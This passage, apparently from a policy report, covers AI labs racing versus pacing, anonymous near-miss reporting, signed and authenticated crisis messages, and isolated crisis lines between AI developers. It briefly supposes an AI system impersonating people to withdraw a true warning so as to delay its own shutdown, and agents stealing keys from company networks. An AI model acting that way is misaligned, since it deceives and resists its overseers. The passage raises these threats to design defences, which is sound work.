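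Their second model, in Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allows companies to pause and resume while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If they race, their profits grow faster, but their technology gets ahead of safety and the risk of disaster rises. If they pace themselves, they develop only as fast as safety research allows. Suppose that racing would raise both companies' profits by 10% a year and that safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development. Pacing then raises profits by 5% a year, so both companies do better by pacing if racing carries an effective risk of disaster of at least:

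(1 − 0.5) × 10% = 5% a year

Companies may still race, because over a middle range of risk the model allows either racing or pacing. Pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide new abilities until they release a product, since a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. OpenAI has taken a small step towards openness. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, it published how the perplexity of its base models, released or unreleased, had changed over time, and suggested that others use this measure of how well a model predicts text to follow progress.

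Both models involve two similar companies that care only about profit and know how the risk grows. In reality, there are more than two developers, and they disagree about the danger. Fudenberg and Koh say that the result on immediate transparency also holds for more than two companies, and that pacing would be easier if companies also cared about harm to the public. The models help show how incentives interact, but they cannot predict what OpenAI or Anthropic would do.

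*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experiment with human players, offers some support for one part of the theory. Participants responded to what their opponent had done before, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A company that has fallen behind may therefore be the least willing to act on a warning, although players in a simplified game risk far less than a company does. In *Import AI 468*, Clark concludes from *Racing to Ruin* that companies need to share information about their work and that others need ways to verify it, which also fits the evidence on warnings. Clark is not a neutral reader, because he co-founded Anthropic, which has called for a coordinated slowdown.

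### Protection for people who report

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots had reason to hesitate before reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. NASA's staff can call the person who filed a report with questions, and they remove names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but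 this protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has run ever since, which suggests that pilots trust it. The number of crashes it has prevented is harder to estimate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved. Because reports are voluntary, a rise in their number may mean more danger or more willingness to report.

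AI developers could report blocked break-ins and other near misses to a similar body that neither sues companies nor sells AI. This would raise h by making honesty less risky. Ten days is far too slow for a crisis, though. A successful break-in is closer to an aviation accident than to a near miss, so the protection probably would not cover the cases that companies most fear reporting. Immunity also lets some careless people avoid punishment. The aviation rules limit this by excluding deliberate violations and pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

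Employees need protection as well. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputes this account.

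### Proving who is speaking

A familiar voice is no longer good evidence of who is calling. In 2025 somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted three foreign ministers. An AI system that wanted to delay its own shutdown could also impersonate someone, for instance by calling every company on a crisis line to withdraw a true warning.

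Ringing back on a registered number stops simple impersonation, but not an attacker who controls the telephone system. A digital signature gives better proof. The sender's device holds a secret key and uses it to attach a code to the message, and the receiver checks the code with a matching public key. The device should never connect to the company's network, where an agent might steal or use the key. For requests with severe consequences, such as shutting down a public service, two officers could each have to sign. A signature shows which device approved the message, but the officer who sent it may still be lying or mistaken.

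Recent news has raised questions about how long signatures will stay secure. On 2 December US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some current cryptography but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to encryption that can resist quantum computers. Two days earlier Anthropic had disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the newer standards. Experts said the attack fell far short of breaking either standard as used today, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

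In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. The confusion is understandable, because a reader could take one official message as reassurance and the other as an alarm. Every message on a crisis line should state separately how bad the problem is now and how soon the receiver needs to act.

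The NSA also told operators to list every place where they rely on digital signatures and to make sure they can replace algorithms quickly. A crisis line needs both precautions. It could also keep a backup that does not rely on mathematical problems being hard to solve. The Washington–Moscow line encrypted messages using tapes of random characters that each side delivered by hand. If such a key is truly random, as long as the message and never reused, no computer can work out the message from the coded text. Officers on a modern line could exchange sealed lists of random codewords in person and use each word once to identify themselves. They would have to guard and replace the lists, but a small group could manage this.

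### Keeping the line working

A crisis line needs separate devices and its own power supply and network connection, so that an agent inside the company's network cannot reach it. The people who maintain the line should not use AI agents that have access to it.

CATALINK, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, applies this thinking to nuclear crises. It is a blueprint for a last-resort system that would connect many governments. Its designers want very simple equipment, which has fewer places for an intruder to hide, and open designs that every participant can inspect, so that no government has to take a rival's equipment on trust. They also plan to use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a program does what its specification requires. The system would run on a mesh network, so a message could take another route if one relay failed.

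The institute set up an international working group on crisis communications in December 2025 and held a workshop in Geneva in February 2026. CATALINK has no record of carrying real warnings, so only its design supports the case for independent equipment. A dedicated network would also be expensive to build. Developers could begin with separate phones and satellite links from different suppliers, and test whether the links still work with their company networks disconnected.

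Frequent tests limit how long a fault can go unnoticed. If faults appear at random times, a daily test leaves one undiscovered for 12 hours on average, while a yearly test leaves it for six months. Some tests should come without notice and at night, and should require the duty officer to find the right engineer, because an automatic reply shows only that the cable works. Each test takes up staff time, and officers may start to treat real messages as drills. To prevent that confusion, test messages should carry a label that nobody uses on real ones.

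Whoever receives a warning should repeat its main details rather than just say "received". Pilots read important instructions back to air traffic controllers, who correct any mistake they hear. A duty officer at Birch could likewise repeat the affected software version, the time and the requested step, then say when Birch will report what it has found. This takes perhaps a minute and lets Alder correct any mistake at once.
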